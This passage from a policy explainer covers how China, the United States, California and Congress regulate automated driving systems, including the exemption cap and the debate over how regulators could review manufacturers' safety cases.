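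China has joined the 1998 treaty but not the 1958 one, so it writes its own rules, including GB 44721:2026, its mandatory national standard for automated driving. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. Greater detail should make decisions by different assessors more consistent, but the government has to revise the standard when a new kind of system doesn't fit it. The UN group already faces a version of this problem, as Japan has asked it to consider whether cars driven by a single end-to-end network need their own requirements.

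### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires the safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its car and know whether it complies. Cars don't need government approval before they go on sale, but NHTSA can test them later, investigate defects and order recalls. This works well for brakes and seat belts because their standards describe repeatable tests. No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives, so developers have no standard to certify its driving against.

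NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish the guidance in chapters, possibly including one on safety cases. Comments are open until the end of July 2027. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its own regulations, but expects it to influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

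Some vehicles do need federal permission. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it can't meet every standard written for a car with a human driver. The company received an exemption in July 2026. A manufacturer can seek an exemption on several grounds, such as by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can attach conditions.

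Under this procedure, NHTSA examines the unusual parts of a vehicle more closely than its driving. An applicant has to explain why a robotaxi without mirrors is no more dangerous than a car with them. Waymo's Jaguars still have mirrors, a steering wheel and pedals, so Waymo didn't need an exemption to run them without drivers. If two companies' driving software were equally good or equally bad, only the company with the unusual vehicle would have to persuade NHTSA of anything before launch.

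The law also caps exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. This limits the public's exposure to robotaxis much less than it appears to, because taxis can drive many more miles than private cars. If 2,500 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. Even at the robotaxi company's claimed rate of 1 injury crash per million miles, they would have 125 injury crashes a year.

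The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that also has no steering wheel or pedals, is about whether a manufacturer can avoid the exemption procedure by certifying such a car itself. If the car meets every standard that applies to it, Tesla needs no exemption and the cap doesn't apply. The answer depends on how lawyers read requirements written for human drivers, not on how often a Cybercab crashes. For example, the federal standard for car brakes has long required a foot control. If NHTSA disagreed with a manufacturer's reading, it would have to act after the manufacturer had certified the car.

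### California and Congress

States fill part of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and full deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission must approve paid passenger service. In April 2025, the department proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles before a car could move to the next stage.

A minimum like this is easy to check, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash only supports a claim that the fleet has at most 60 injury crashes per million miles, which is 30 times the human rate in the robotaxi company's city. A fleet that averaged 10 per million miles would have a 61 per cent chance of driving that distance without an injury crash. The minimum can exclude a company that has hardly tested its cars, but the department needs other evidence to decide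 whether the remaining companies' cars are safe.

The SELF DRIVE Act, as Representative Bob Latta introduced it in February 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. Sidley describes it as a bill to clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

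Consumer Reports wants any federal law to preserve the powers of states and cities. In its December 2024 survey, 52 per cent of American adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use local roads, and 21 per cent thought it should not. The Cruise case supports this view, because California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, before Cruise had filed its recall with NHTSA. Carmakers reply that different rules in every state raise costs and delay useful technology. A federal law could answer both concerns by setting common technical requirements while letting states suspend a service that proves dangerous on their roads.

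### Judgement or a fixed threshold?

The argument for leaving the decision to judgement is that nobody yet knows which numbers to require. A fixed list of tests would suit the cars that existed when officials wrote it, and manufacturers would tune their software to pass. A safety case lets a company with an unusual design explain why that design is safe. It also makes the company look for dangers that officials haven't thought of.

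The Alliance accepts part of this argument. It supported adoption of the GTR, likes structured safety cases and thinks it is too early to set a benchmark for human drivers. But it objects that the GTR requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are sufficient, which leaves the testing obligation open-ended. It also opposes government review of safety cases before launch, and wants NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement afterwards.

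At least until better measures exist, there would be no numerical limit and no official decision before launch. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could then become "unreviewed self-attestations". Enforcement after launch works well for frequent faults, such as the Waymo violations that cameras on Austin's school buses recorded within weeks, but poorly for rare ones. Suppose 2,500 exempted taxis drive 125 million miles in a year and have twice the human rate of 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles. They would have about 5 fatal crashes, compared with 2.5 for human drivers over the same distance. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have 5 or more in about one year in nine, so NHTSA couldn't be sure from the count alone that the taxis were worse.

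The Alliance's more practical objection is that no authority has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR calls for. It also objects that the GTR sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to appeal. Carmakers have an interest in making review look impractical, but the workload would be heavy. Aurora's safety case for driverless trucks had almost 500 claims. An assessor who spent one day on each would need more than two years, and the developer would have changed its software many times by then.

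Assessors therefore have to examine a sample. If 25 of 500 claims have poor support, a random sample of 50 has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one claim is wrong, such as the claim that it is always safe to pull over after a collision, a sample of the same size has only a 10 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can expose a careless company, but an assessor needs to know where dangerous mistakes usually occur to find a single one.

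An authority could avoid repeated assessments by approving a driving system once and letting several carmakers install it, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. Britain has raised this possibility for Regulation No. 185, but notes in its paper that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The authority would still have to check each new vehicle's brakes and sensor positions, because the evidence for the driving system depends on both.

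Outsiders have the least information. Under the UN rules, reports go to authorities, so the public may not see them. The Alliance wants strict protection for trade secrets, including confidentiality agreements for every reviewer, though it accepts redacted public versions where appropriate. It also fears that opponents in American lawsuits could use a company's internal safety analyses as admissions of fault.

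This fear could make safety cases less complete. A careful author records every serious doubt about a claim, but a company has a reason to leave those doubts out if it expects them to be read aloud in court. Protecting the records from lawsuits would encourage candour, but it could also deprive an injured person of proof that the company knew about a fault. Regulators could avoid part of this conflict by publishing less sensitive facts that would not disclose how the software works, such as the crash rate the company claimed, the miles and test results that supported it, and the authority's reasons for accepting them.
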